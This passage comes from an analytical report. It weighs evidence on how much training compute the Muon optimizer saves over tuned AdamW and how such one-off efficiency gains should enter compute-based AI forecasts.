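Training runs slightly slower with Muon, even though the Muon totals are higher, because only the model's share of the computation processes tokens. For Kimi K2, that share falls from 1,051 to 1,029, a slowdown of 2.1%. For Qwen3, the slowdown is 3.8%. Muon adds about 5% more arithmetic in both cases, but this takes less than 5% of the time, probably because chips perform large matrix multiplications more efficiently than the rest of training. NVIDIA ran the tests on 256 chips for Kimi K2 and 8 for Qwen3. A production run with larger batches would probably have a lower overhead.

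These figures make it possible to turn a token saving into a saving in compute or cost. If *R* is AdamW's tokens divided by Muon's, for a model of fixed size, then

$$\text{compute gain} = \frac{R}{1 + h}, \qquad \text{time gain} = R \times \frac{s_{\text{Muon}}}{s_{\text{AdamW}}}$$

where *h* is the extra arithmetic as a fraction of the model's own, and *s* is the speed at which the chips do the model's arithmetic. Cost follows time if the developer pays by the chip-hour. With the Kimi K2 figures, *h* is 0.05 and the ratio of speeds is 0.979:

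| Saving before Muon's own cost | *R* | Compute gain | Time gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Essential AI, low end) | 1.11× | 1.06× | 1.09× |
| 15% (Essential AI, high end) | 1.18× | 1.12× | 1.15× |
| 48% (Moonshot AI) | 1.92× | 1.83× | 1.88× |

Moonshot's figure belongs in this table because Liu and colleagues define compute as six FLOP per weight per token, which excludes Muon's arithmetic. This overhead barely affects a gain as large as Moonshot's, but it removes almost half of a 10% saving when measured in FLOP.

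### NVIDIA's comparison at larger scale

Khona and colleagues published the largest controlled comparison of these optimizers among the studies here. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens. The AdamW run used batches of 25 million tokens, and the Muon runs used 25, 50 and 75 million. With equal batches, Muon's training loss was lower and had fewer sudden jumps. Muon averaged 82.5 on mathematics, compared with 79.7 for AdamW, and both averaged 62.2 on coding.

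They also trained a model with 72 billion weights, 8 billion of them active, on 1 trillion tokens. Muon again had the lower loss and scored higher in coding (63.5 to 59.0), while AdamW scored higher in mathematics (84.0 to 80.8). This comparison is less controlled because the Muon run used batches twice as large and, unlike the AdamW run, increased the batch size gradually at the start.

Khona and colleagues set the learning rates by matching the size of the optimizers' updates instead of searching separately for each optimizer. They did not systematically tune ε, the small constant in AdamW's denominator. They also used 16 Newton–Schulz rounds instead of the usual five, which adds computation to each step. Most importantly for the 2× claim, they report differences in loss and benchmark scores but no compute ratio, which would have required AdamW runs of several lengths.

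| Comparison | Compute of the largest pair | Result for Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, scaling curves | 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.9× compute gain |
| Essential AI | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.11× to 1.18× token gain |
| Liu and colleagues, Moonlight at 1.2 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²² FLOP | Higher scores on 10 of 11 benchmarks |
| Khona and colleagues, 30 billion weights | 5.4 × 10²² FLOP | Lower loss, mostly higher scores |

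Llama 3 405B used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 700 times as much as the largest pair in the table and about 30,000 times as much as the largest pair with a numerical gain.

Khona and colleagues also tested SOAP, which rotates each gradient before applying Adam's rescaling. An improved version of SOAP slightly outperformed Muon, and they recommend it where memory allows. In that test, they ran Muon by splitting each matrix into blocks and orthogonalizing each block separately, which avoids communication between chips but only approximates Muon's usual update. Developers who take this shortcut may not get the gain Muon showed in small experiments.

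### What adoption shows

Moonshot trained Moonlight with Muon, and NVIDIA lists Kimi K2 and GLM-5 among the leading open models that used it. METR says GLM-4.5, an earlier GLM model, also used Muon. Developers of very large models have therefore judged Muon worth the engineering work, and their completed runs show that it is stable enough for training at that scale.

Developers' adoption of Muon does not show that it halves training compute. On NVIDIA's figures for Kimi K2, Muon needs to save only about 2% of the tokens to offset its slower steps. An expected saving comfortably above 2% could justify the switch, so adoption is consistent with both Essential AI's saving of 10–15% and Moonshot's of 48%. A developer might also choose Muon because it tolerates larger batches or needs less memory. To measure the gain, a developer would have to train the same model again with AdamW, which would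 roughly double the cost of the project.

Continued use of AdamW is just as hard to interpret. The baseline in Khona and colleagues' 30-billion-weight comparison was NVIDIA's original AdamW recipe for its Nemotron models. A developer who stays with a recipe like that avoids rewriting the code that divides work between chips and keeps the settings that engineers have already tuned. It could reasonably keep AdamW even if Muon saved 10% of the tokens, but that would be much harder to justify if Muon halved the compute.

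## Muon against carefully tuned AdamW

Moonshot AI's estimate that Muon needs about half of AdamW's compute and Essential AI's saving of 10–15% both depend on how well AdamW did in the comparison runs. Poor settings make an optimizer use more compute than it needs, so

$$\text{measured gain} = \text{true gain} \times \frac{d_{\text{AdamW}}}{d_{\text{Muon}}}$$

where *d* is the factor by which imperfect settings raise an optimizer's compute. Suppose that Muon is really 1.2 times as efficient as AdamW, and that poor settings raise AdamW's compute by a factor of 1.3 and Muon's by 1.05. The measured gain is then 1.49×, and someone who sees only the two loss curves can't tell how much of it comes from the optimizer.

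The factor *d* can be as large as 2. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) studied 11 optimizers in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They took the AdamW recipe that OpenAI published with GPT-3 in 2020, changed only the learning rate for a model with 100 million weights, and made training up to twice as fast. Several papers that proposed improvements on AdamW, including MARS and Cautious AdamW, had used that recipe as their baseline, so AdamW with a better learning rate would have shown a 2× speedup against it. Wen and colleagues also list ten published speedups over AdamW, and eight of them are exactly 2×.

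A comparison with AdamW can mislead even when AdamW's learning rate is tuned. The developers of the optimizer Sophia searched for AdamW's best peak learning rate and reported a 2× speedup. But their code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it is with properly shuffled text. In Wen and colleagues' runs, Sophia gave no significant speedup on models with fewer than 500 million weights.

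Moonshot's claim does not depend on the GPT-3 recipe, because Liu and colleagues did their own search for AdamW's settings.

### The speedrun's step-count track

One track of the NanoGPT speedrun allows changes only to the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and some hyperparameters. The score is the number of steps needed to reach a validation loss of 3.28. To allow for luck, a single run has to finish below 3.275. *Leaderboard*, a page where AI agents log their attempts, lists three baselines from Jordan's repository, all dated April 26, 2026:

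| Optimizer | Learning rate | Weight decay | Steps | AdamW's steps divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.0015 | 0.1 | 5,625 | 1.00 |
| Muon | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3,600 | 1.56 |
| Muon | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 3,500 | 1.61 |

Increasing two of Muon's settings by 25% raised its advantage from 1.56× to 1.61×. Tuning AdamW would reduce this advantage, for example to 1.4× if a better recipe cut AdamW's step count to 4,900.

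Contestants quickly improved on Muon's baseline. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), Prime Intellect describes letting Codex and Claude Code work on the track for two weeks. The agents did about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 chip-hours, and brought the record to 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

The April AdamW baseline is 1.92× the new record, almost exactly the claimed halving. But 1.19× of that came in under three weeks from further changes to the optimizer, the schedules and the starting weights, which is as much as Essential AI's estimate of Muon's entire advantage over AdamW. The 1.92× also compares a recipe that followed thousands of trials with a baseline from before they began, so it is weak evidence of how the optimizers would compare after equal tuning.

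### How Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers

Wen and colleagues tried to make *d* close to 1 for every optimizer. They trained Transformers with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion weights on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and compared final losses on C4. They trained each size on 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per weight. About 20 is optimal under the Chinchilla law, but developers often use more.

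The search had three phases:

1. For six combinations of model size and training length, they varied one setting at a time over a grid and held the others fixed. They kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until nothing helped. For AdamW, the settings were the learning rate, weight decay, warmup (the steps over which the learning rate rises at the start), the two averaging rates, ε, the limit on gradient size and the batch size.
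2. They found which settings had to change with scale and searched only those for six more combinations. AdamW had four such settings, and Muon had only the learning rate.
3. They fitted a formula to the best values and used it to predict settings for the model with 1.2 billion weights.

One of their searches shows how much baseline tuning can matter. For the 300-million-weight model, AdamW with a sensible learning rate initially reached a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warmup and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263, while Muon's best loss was 3.224. Interpolating between the AdamW losses in their tables gives Muon an advantage of about 1.3× in tokens over the tuned AdamW and about 1.6× over the initial one. Leaving warmup and batch size untuned, as many papers do, would therefore have roughly doubled Muon's measured gain on a log scale.

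### A gain that falls from 1.4× to 1.1×

To turn a loss into a gain, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size and read off how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer. The table gives the final losses for AdamW, Muon and NAdamW, a small variant of AdamW:

| Weights | Tokens per weight | AdamW | NAdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 20 | 3.529 | 3.531 | 3.464 |
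| 130 million | 160 | 3.262 | 3.251 | 3.240 |
| 300 million | 20 | 3.264 | 3.248 | 3.224 |
| 300 million | 160 | 3.043 | 3.039 | 3.032 |
| 520 million | 20 | 3.110 | 3.100 | 3.073 |
| 520 million | 160 | 2.913 | 2.907 | 2.900 |

Muon won every comparison, but no optimizer in the study came close to a 2× gain. The largest gain was 1.4×, on the smallest model. The gain was roughly 1.3× at 300 million and 520 million weights, and about 1.1× at 1.2 billion. At that size, Muon no longer improved benchmark scores. After 193 billion tokens, AdamW averaged 67.15 over ten benchmarks and Muon averaged 66.98.

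NAdamW also gained about 1.1× over AdamW at 1.2 billion weights. It changes one line of the rule, replacing AdamW's running average of the gradient *m* with

$$\tilde m_t = \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t$$

which gives the newest gradient extra weight. This is known as Nesterov momentum, and it adds almost no computation. The usual version of Muon includes it and the usual version of AdamW does not, so a comparison between them credits Muon with an improvement that AdamW could have had too. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon had no significant advantage over NAdamW.

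The 1.1× is less certain than the figures for smaller models. Wen and colleagues searched thoroughly at up to 520 million weights, but they took the settings at 1.2 billion from the formula. They checked the formula with a full search for AdamW, and its settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best (0.006 according to *Fantastic Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, an earlier web report on the project). They describe no such check for Muon. On the loss curve they fitted for AdamW, an error of 0.003 corresponds to about 6% of the tokens in their longest run at this size, and 0.006 to about 12%. So part of the drop from 1.3× to 1.1× could come from slightly wrong settings for Muon.

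They also predict that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights and 20 tokens per weight. This is weak evidence, because their fitted formulas give losses of 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon, and that gap of 0.002 is smaller than the typical errors of the two fits, 0.003 and 0.005. The formulas also give different values for the loss that no model can remove, 1.73 for AdamW and 1.81 for Muon. That loss should depend on the text and not on the optimizer, so the fits probably cannot separate it from the other terms.

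The 1.1× figure may also be too generous. Wen and colleagues measured the gain in tokens and ignored the extra time Muon takes per step, on the grounds that a good implementation keeps it below 10%. If the extra time were close to 10%, a 1.1× gain in tokens would save almost no training time.

### Rankings that change during training

Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse more than once during a run, mostly while the learning rate falls towards zero in the later part of training. Weight decay, for example, raises the loss while the learning rate is high but lowers it by the end. A researcher who compared two runs halfway would therefore choose too little weight decay, or favor an optimizer that happened to use less.

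They recommend comparing only finished runs, and criticize Moonshot for comparing the benchmark scores of Moonlight and Moonlight-A partway through training. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the 52% figure, which comes from Moonshot's smaller models that completed their training schedules.

Small errors in settings can also reverse a ranking. For a 520-million-weight model trained on 160 tokens per weight, doubling SOAP's learning rate from its best value erased its lead over MARS, although training remained stable. Copying settings from one optimizer to another has a similar effect because the best values differ so much. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW but about 0.6 for Lion.

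The ranking of optimizers also depends on the length of training. Wen and colleagues report that Muon is best at 20 to 80 tokens per weight, and that SOAP and Kron, which also transform each gradient with matrices, overtake it at 160. Their tables support this only weakly. At 160 tokens per weight, the three final losses differ by at most 0.002 at every model size, less than the 0.003 they require to accept a new setting. The evidence is better at 320 tokens per weight, where SOAP beat Muon on both models they tested. Khona and colleagues likewise found that an improved SOAP slightly outperformed Muon in a much larger run.

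### Small batches favor a different winner

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi ran a similar benchmark at about the same time but ranked the optimizers differently, with MARS and AdEMAMix ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues think batch size explains most of the disagreement. Semenov's team did its most careful tuning with batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Both MARS and AdEMAMix are designed to reduce noise in gradients, which helps less with larger batches.

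Semenov's team also trained models with 720 million weights on batches of 1 million tokens, so batch size cannot fully explain why the two teams' results differ. Those runs used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, carried over from smaller models. Wen's team searched again at 520 million weights and found that 0.004 to 0.008 worked better. It also tuned Muon's learning rate separately from that of the AdamW part, which updates the embedding table. Each team has a reason to think its own setup is fairer, and the result depends on choices that are easy to miss in either paper.

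### Equal data and equal time

Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues compared the optimizers under separate limits on data, time and tuning in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026). They used a single Nvidia A100 chip to train two language models, with 17.7 million and 33.6 million weights, and two small image classifiers. They tried 23 settings for each optimizer on each task. After choosing the best, they repeated every run five times and paired each Muon run with an AdamW run that had the same starting weights and data order.

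Given the same amount of data, Muon beat AdamW in all 20 pairs. Its test loss was lower by 4.8% and 7.0% on the language tasks, and by 11.5% and 26.0% on the image tasks. Given equal training time, Muon kept its lead on images, but AdamW did better on language. Averaged over the run, AdamW's validation loss was 7.0% lower on the smaller language model and 3.4% lower on the larger one. At the end of the larger model's run, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

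Muon processed only 34–47% as many examples per second as AdamW. Optimizer updates took 56–70% of training time with Muon and 6–9% with AdamW. The language models trained on only 4,096 tokens per step, which raises Muon's share of the computation. But at approximately 30*m*³ FLOP per matrix, Newton–Schulz adds at most about 8% to the arithmetic of the smaller language model and 20% to that of the larger one, so arithmetic explains only a small part of the slowdown. The rest may come from many small matrix operations that leave most of the chip idle, although Akhtar and colleagues did not measure this.

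These times are a poor guide to large runs. Akhtar and colleagues point out that the slowdown is much smaller in published tests on a model with 8 billion weights. In their own setup, three rounds of Newton–Schulz instead of five cut training time by 22% and worsened the average loss by only 0.7%. The language models were also barely trained, on about 20 million tokens. They finished with a test loss above 5, at which the typical probability of the correct next token is under 1%.

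Their result on tuning is more useful. They shuffled each pool of 23 candidates many times and asked how far the best of the first few fell short of the best in the pool:

| Candidates tried | AdamW's shortfall | Muon's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Muon loses more when a developer can run only a few trials. This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding that only Muon's learning rate needs adjusting with scale, because the two findings concern different things. Random draws from a wide pool of settings include bad learning rates, which hurt Muon badly. But the best learning rate for Muon's matrices was 0.01 on all four of Akhtar and colleagues' tasks, while AdamW's best value was 0.001 on one and 0.0003 on the other three. A developer who already knows a good value for Muon may need very little searching.

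Wen and colleagues note that an analysis of an earlier round of the AlgoPerf benchmark also found that optimizers that transform the gradient with matrices can beat AdamW, as can methods that reduce noise, such as Nesterov momentum.

### Lingle's tests at 1.2 and 4.7 billion weights

Two blog posts by Lingle, both titled *AdamW or Muon?*, extend the comparison to a larger model. In each test, Lingle searched learning rates in factor-of-two steps separately for each optimizer and used a weight decay of 0.1 for both.

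| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.2 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Tokens per batch | 262,144 | 2,097,152 |
| AdamW steps | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Muon steps | 100,000 | 43,000 |
| AdamW validation loss | 2.516 | 2.243 |
| Muon validation loss | 2.514 | 2.237 |

The first test gave both optimizers the same number of tokens. Lingle calls Muon's margin of 0.002 nontrivial, but on the AdamW curves that Liu and Wen fitted, it is equivalent to only 1–2% more tokens. Different starting weights could plausibly produce a gap of that size.

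In the second test, Lingle gave Muon fewer steps so that both runs would take the same time. Both runs completed their learning-rate schedules, which avoids comparing unfinished runs. Muon reached a loss 0.006 lower with 14% fewer tokens. On the same fitted curves, that gap corresponds to 5–10% more training, so Muon's advantage is about 1.05× to 1.1× in time and 1.2× to 1.3× in tokens.

Those two figures differ because a Muon step took about 16% longer than an AdamW step in Lingle's code. NVIDIA measured slowdowns of only 2–4% with better software. With an overhead of 3%, Lingle's token gain would make training about 1.2× faster.

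Muon's token gain was much larger in the second test than in the first, the opposite of the trend Wen and colleagues found. But the second test used a model four times as large and batches eight times as large, so it cannot separate the effects of model size and batch size. Lingle had noted after the first test that its batch size suited AdamW and might not suit Muon.

### Why the estimates range from 1.1× to 2×

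| Weights | Comparison | Muon's gain over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 class | Speedrun step-count baselines | 1.56× to 1.61× |
| 130 million | Wen and colleagues | 1.4× |
| 300 to 520 million | Wen and colleagues | 1.3× |
| 1.1 billion | *NorMuon* | 1.09× to 1.13× |
| 1.2 billion | Wen and colleagues | 1.1× |
| 1.2 billion | Lingle | 1.01× to 1.02× |
| Up to 1.5 billion | Liu and colleagues | 1.9× |
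| Up to 4 billion | Essential AI | 1.11× to 1.18× |
| 4.7 billion | Lingle | 1.2× to 1.3× |

These gains are in tokens, except Liu and colleagues' figure, which is in compute. Model size alone doesn't explain why they differ, because Moonshot's largest test model was about as big as the one on which Wen and colleagues found 1.1×. Length of training doesn't explain the difference either, because Moonshot trained on about 20 to 26 tokens per weight, at the short end of the range Wen and colleagues tested.

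Moonshot found a larger compute gain from Muon than Wen and colleagues did because it measured a larger drop in loss, and converting loss into compute magnified the difference. On Moonshot's fitted curves, a model with 545 million weights had a loss of about 2.70 with AdamW and 2.59 with Muon, a difference of 4%. Wen and colleagues' model of nearly the same size showed a difference of only 1.2%. If Moonshot had also found a 1.2% difference, its AdamW curve would have given a gain of about 1.25×, close to Wen and colleagues' 1.3×, so the conversion method does not explain the disagreement.

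Tuning could account for part of the gap, since Liu and colleagues do not list AdamW's weight decay or its two averaging rates among the settings they searched. But in Wen and colleagues' search at 130 million weights, moving one averaging rate from 0.98 to 0.95 or 0.9 raised AdamW's loss by 0.2% or 0.5%, respectively, and moving the other from 0.9 to 0.95 raised it by 0.3%. Moving that second rate to 0.98 raised the loss by 10%, but a developer would probably notice a run that bad. Several settings would have to be wrong together to add almost three percentage points, and Moonshot ran Muon on AdamW's settings, which should have narrowed the gap. The remaining difference may come from Moonshot's proprietary text or its model design.

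Batch size is the strongest reason to think 1.1× understates Muon's value in very large runs. Wen and colleagues let each optimizer use the batch size that suited it. For their 300-million-weight model, halving AdamW's batch from about 1 million to 0.5 million tokens lowered the loss by 0.019, worth roughly 10% of the tokens. A developer who has to split a batch over thousands of chips cannot choose the smaller batch. Essential AI found that Muon's advantage holds steady or grows as batches get larger, and Lingle's second test fits that pattern. So even if Muon's gain shrinks with model size at a fixed batch size, it might hold up in practice because developers use larger batches for larger models.

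The evidence best supports a gain of 1.1× to 1.3× for Muon over a carefully tuned AdamW at around 1 to 5 billion weights. If the compute needed for a given loss falls threefold a year, this equals one to three months of progress, compared with seven months for Moonshot's figure of about 2×. No independent team has reproduced a 2× gain over an AdamW baseline that it tuned as well as Muon.

### An experiment that could settle the question

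There is still no measurement of Muon's compute-equivalent gain over AdamW on a large model at the batch size a developer would use in practice. The least compute-intensive way to get one would be to add longer AdamW runs to Khona and colleagues' comparison on a model with 30 billion weights, in which each run took about 5.4 × 10²² FLOP.

A developer could train that model with AdamW on 1.1, 1.3 and 1.9 times as many tokens, with each run completing its own learning-rate schedule. Wen and colleagues' estimate would hold at this scale if the 1.1× run matched Muon's loss, and Moonshot's would hold if only the 1.9× run did. Trying three learning rates at each length, and three for Muon, would take about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP in total, or about 2% of the compute Meta used for Llama 3 405B.

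Adding NAdamW would show whether the gain comes from orthogonalization or from Nesterov momentum. Repeating the comparison with a smaller model at the same batch size, and again with a smaller batch, would separate the effect of model size from that of batch size. Training the smaller models would take relatively little compute and would also show whether a gain measured at 1 billion weights predicts the gain at 30 billion, which anyone extrapolating from the existing experiments has to assume.

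## What optimizer gains change in compute-based forecasts

Many forecasts of AI capabilities start from two quantities: how much computation developers will spend on training, and how far each operation will go. Forecasters multiply them to get effective compute:

$$E(t) = A(t) \times C(t)$$

*C* is training compute, and *A* is algorithmic efficiency relative to a fixed reference date. Epoch AI explains that if better software cuts the compute needed for every result to a third, a developer with the same budget can reach a result that used to need three times as much compute. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then counts as 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

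The growth rates of compute and efficiency also multiply. If training compute grows 4.5× a year and efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 13.5×. On a log scale, 58% of the growth comes from compute and 42% from efficiency. A new optimizer raises efficiency (*A*) without changing training compute (*C*).

The formula is exact only when a gain is the same at every scale. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM changes with scale, and it is uncertain whether Muon's gain over AdamW does too.

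### Where algorithmic progress enters the forecasts

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an early compute-based forecast, lets the user choose a yearly rate of efficiency improvement. The default, based on research on image recognition, is 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5×) a year, with an 80% interval from about 1.8× to 6×. A second parameter, based on an internal poll, adjusts for differences between image recognition and more advanced systems.

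*Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a note that accompanies a timelines forecast focused on coding, combines several estimates to put software progress at about 4× a year. Two researchers the author consulted thought software made up about half of all progress, which implies about 4.5×. The author also considers raising the rate by a third on a log scale, from 4× to 6.3×, to allow for algorithms whose gains grow with compute, but is highly uncertain about the size of this adjustment.

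Gundlach and colleagues object that many forecasts assume smooth exponential gains in efficiency whatever the level of compute. Their examples are the *AI 2027* scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues and GATE, a model of AI automation by Erdil and colleagues.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead makes progress depend on the compute that developers use for research:

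$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E_{\text{exp}}^{\lambda}$$

Here *E*exp is experimental compute, λ is how strongly progress responds to it, and β is how quickly ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises. The simplest version leaves out human researchers because it assumes compute is the main bottleneck.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a feedback loop in which higher efficiency produces more capable AI, which then helps improve efficiency further. In all of these models, the optimizer is one of many factors included in *A*.

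### Converting a gain into months

To express a one-off gain *g* as time, divide its logarithm by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor *r*:

$$\text{months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln g}{\ln r}$$

The answer depends on which growth rate serves as the yardstick:

| Yardstick | 1.1× gain | 1.4× gain | 2× gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress at 3× a year | 1.0 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Algorithmic progress at 10× a year | 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
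| Algorithmic progress at 60× a year | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Training compute at 4.5× a year | 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Effective compute at 13.5× a year | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

The 3× rate comes from Ho and colleagues, the 10× is Epoch AI's recent best guess, and the 60× is MIRI's weighted average. The two faster rates also include gains from better data.

The last row matters most for a forecast. If AI reaches some milestone at a fixed amount of effective compute, a 2× gain that the forecast had left out brings the milestone forward by 3.2 months. The 7.6 months in the first row is how long ordinary algorithmic progress would take to deliver the same saving. It overstates the effect on the date because compute keeps growing too. The best-tuned comparisons support a gain of 1.1× to 1.3×, which would bring the milestone forward by two to five weeks.

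Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that effective compute has recently grown about 10× a year. At that rate, a 2× gain brings the milestone forward by 3.6 months instead of 3.2.

These figures assume that the saving covers all training compute, but Muon's measured savings are in pretraining. If a developer spent half of its compute on pretraining and half on later stages such as reinforcement learning, halving the pretraining compute would cut the total by only a quarter. The 2× gain would become 1.33×, and the 3.2 months would become 1.3 months.

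### One-off gains and the growth rate

Muon raises efficiency once, when developers adopt it. It does not make efficiency grow faster in later years. Confusing the two has a large effect on long forecasts. Suppose that effective compute grows 13.5× a year and a milestone needs 1,000 times today's amount, or a million times:

| Forecast | 1,000× milestone | 1,000,000× milestone |
|---|---|---|
| No new optimizer | 31.8 months | 63.7 months |
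| A single 2× gain now | 28.7 months | 60.5 months |
| A 2× gain every year | 25.2 months | 50.3 months |

A one-time gain saves 3.2 months in either case. If the forecaster wrongly treats it as a yearly gain, the error is larger for more distant milestones.

Optimizers contribute to the growth rate if researchers keep inventing better ones. A combined gain of 2× per decade would average 1.07× a year, which is 6% of a 3× yearly rate on a log scale.

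Most forecasts already include optimizer gains, since the 3× annual rate of efficiency progress covers the years when Adam and AdamW spread. Extending that rate assumes that similar improvements will keep arriving, and Muon is one of them. If efficiency rises 3× in a year and Muon supplies 1.2× of that, everything else supplies 2.5×. A forecaster who multiplies the 3× by another 1.2× gets 3.6× and counts Muon's gain twice.

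A forecast can also count an optimizer's gain twice if its starting model was trained with that optimizer. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 with Muon, so Kimi K2's measured capabilities already reflect whatever Muon contributed. A forecast that starts from Kimi K2 and then adds Muon's gain to the model's effective compute counts that gain twice.

A forecaster should add the gain when the forecast builds up the yearly rate from individual innovations instead of a historical trend, or when the gain is much larger than the trend would suggest. If Muon really gave 2× in a single year, the other innovations would need to supply only 1.5× to match the trend. If they supplied their usual 2× or more, the year would beat the trend, and the surplus would be new information.

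### How long the head start lasts

Even a one-off gain may not last. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the yearly growth rate of *A* falls as *A* rises, because ideas get harder to find. An unexpected gain therefore slows later progress.

Take the simple case in which β is 1 and efficiency would otherwise triple every year. Research then adds a fixed amount to *A* each year, whatever its current level. Without the new optimizer, efficiency goes from 1 to 3 to 9. With a 2× gain at the start, it goes from 2 to 4 to 10. The advantage shrinks from 2× to 1.33× after one year and 1.11× after two. (This assumes that the optimizer uses up part of a common stock of possible improvements. If optimizer research has no effect on how hard other ideas are to find, the gain lasts.)

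The feedback loop in the model of Cunningham and colleagues works in the opposite direction. More capable AI makes research more productive, which partly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By their figures, the index rises by 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute, so doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points.

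They estimate that progress would become self-sustaining if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough estimate based on engineers' reported productivity gains since the launch of coding agents gives about 9%. The table applies these figures to a one-off 2× gain, again with β at 1 and a trend of 3× a year:

| Rise in research productivity per index point | Advantage after one year | Advantage after two years |
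|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33× | 1.11× |
| 9% | 1.59× | 1.35× |
| 15% | 2× | 2× |

Above 15%, the advantage from a one-off optimizer gain would grow over time instead of fading. The same threshold determines whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration.

The 15% threshold is shaky. Cunningham and colleagues get it by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. If efficiency grows 10× a year instead, their formula gives about 7%, which is below their 9% estimate. The threshold would be higher than 15% if total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, and they cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months. They also assume that efficiency and compute affect capability in the same way, which would be wrong if most algorithmic gains depend on scale.

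Evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun suggests that the difficulty of finding new ideas may rise more slowly than in these examples. METR found that the human effort needed for each 1% speedup stayed about the same while the record fell from 3 to 1.5 minutes, which implies a β near zero. At that value, a one-off gain would not fade even without help from AI. METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range.

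### If compute growth slows

A slowdown in compute growth could reduce algorithmic progress. Developers might have less compute for experiments and so find fewer improvements. They might also miss further gains from existing improvements, because some of these become more valuable only as training runs get larger.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* accounts for the experiments lost when compute growth slows. In its equation, the long-run log growth rate of efficiency is λ/β times that of experimental compute, so halving the log growth rate of compute eventually halves the rate of algorithmic progress too. Effective compute would then grow 3.7× a year instead of 13.5×. A 2× gain from an optimizer would be worth 6.4 months of progress instead of 3.2, because effective compute would take twice as long to double.

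The speedrun offers some evidence against the assumption that compute is the main bottleneck. Two prolific contributors told METR they had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all their records, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." But a speedrun takes less than two minutes, while a useful experiment for a frontier model can use far more compute than a contributor could afford.

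Gundlach and colleagues find that gains that depend on scale make up 88% of the total they reconstruct, measured logarithmically. They conclude that limits from energy, chips or regulation could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Such limits could also hide new ideas, since an algorithm that helps only in very large runs may look useless in small ones.

Forethought uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to estimate how much efficiency gains depend on growing compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400× along the historical path of growing compute, but would have risen only 155× with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Fixing compute lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13. Most of the remaining 155× comes from the Transformer, so doublings would take far longer in a period without a comparable invention. Gundlach and colleagues have since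 lowered their totals, so the finding that doublings take longer with fixed compute is more reliable than the estimate of how much longer.

Forethought also sets out the opposite reading of this argument. If larger training runs make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers might find at 10³² FLOP. A developer who reached that scale and then stopped adding compute might still have many unexplored improvements available. Scale-dependence therefore leaves open whether progress at fixed compute would be slower or faster than people expect.

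Much of this depends on pretraining loss, where the evidence is best. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers produced much of the recent improvement in reasoning. Forethought suspects that it also works better at larger scale, but finds no conclusive experiment. Some data filtering may instead help small models and lose its value in large runs.

### Whether optimizer gains depend on scale

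Existing measurements suggest that optimizer gains are closer to the kind that would persist if compute growth slowed. In a small-scale test by Gundlach and colleagues, AdamW's gain over SGD stayed roughly constant as compute grew.

Results from Moonshot AI and from Wen and colleagues suggest that Muon's gain shrinks in larger runs, while Essential AI found that it holds steady or grows with batch size. None of these results suggests that the gain grows the way the Transformer's advantage does.

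If compute stopped growing, developers would have less reason to increase batch sizes, and any extra advantage Muon gets from larger batches would stop growing. The gain it already provides would remain.

An optimizer gain of a given size would make up a larger share of algorithmic progress if that progress slowed. A 1.2× gain accounts for 15% of one year's progress on a log scale if algorithmic efficiency doubles every 7 months, and 28% if it doubles every 13 months.

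Forethought's point about discovery applies differently to optimizers. A scale-dependent algorithm gets easier to recognize as runs grow, because its advantage eventually exceeds what careful tuning of the old method could produce. Even a badly built Transformer would now beat a well-tuned LSTM. An optimizer advantage of 1.1× to 1.3× never becomes that obvious, because it is about as large as the errors from a poor learning rate or batch size, and bigger experiments only make it more expensive to check. This probably explains why researchers still disagree about Muon's gain even though developers have used it in very large models.

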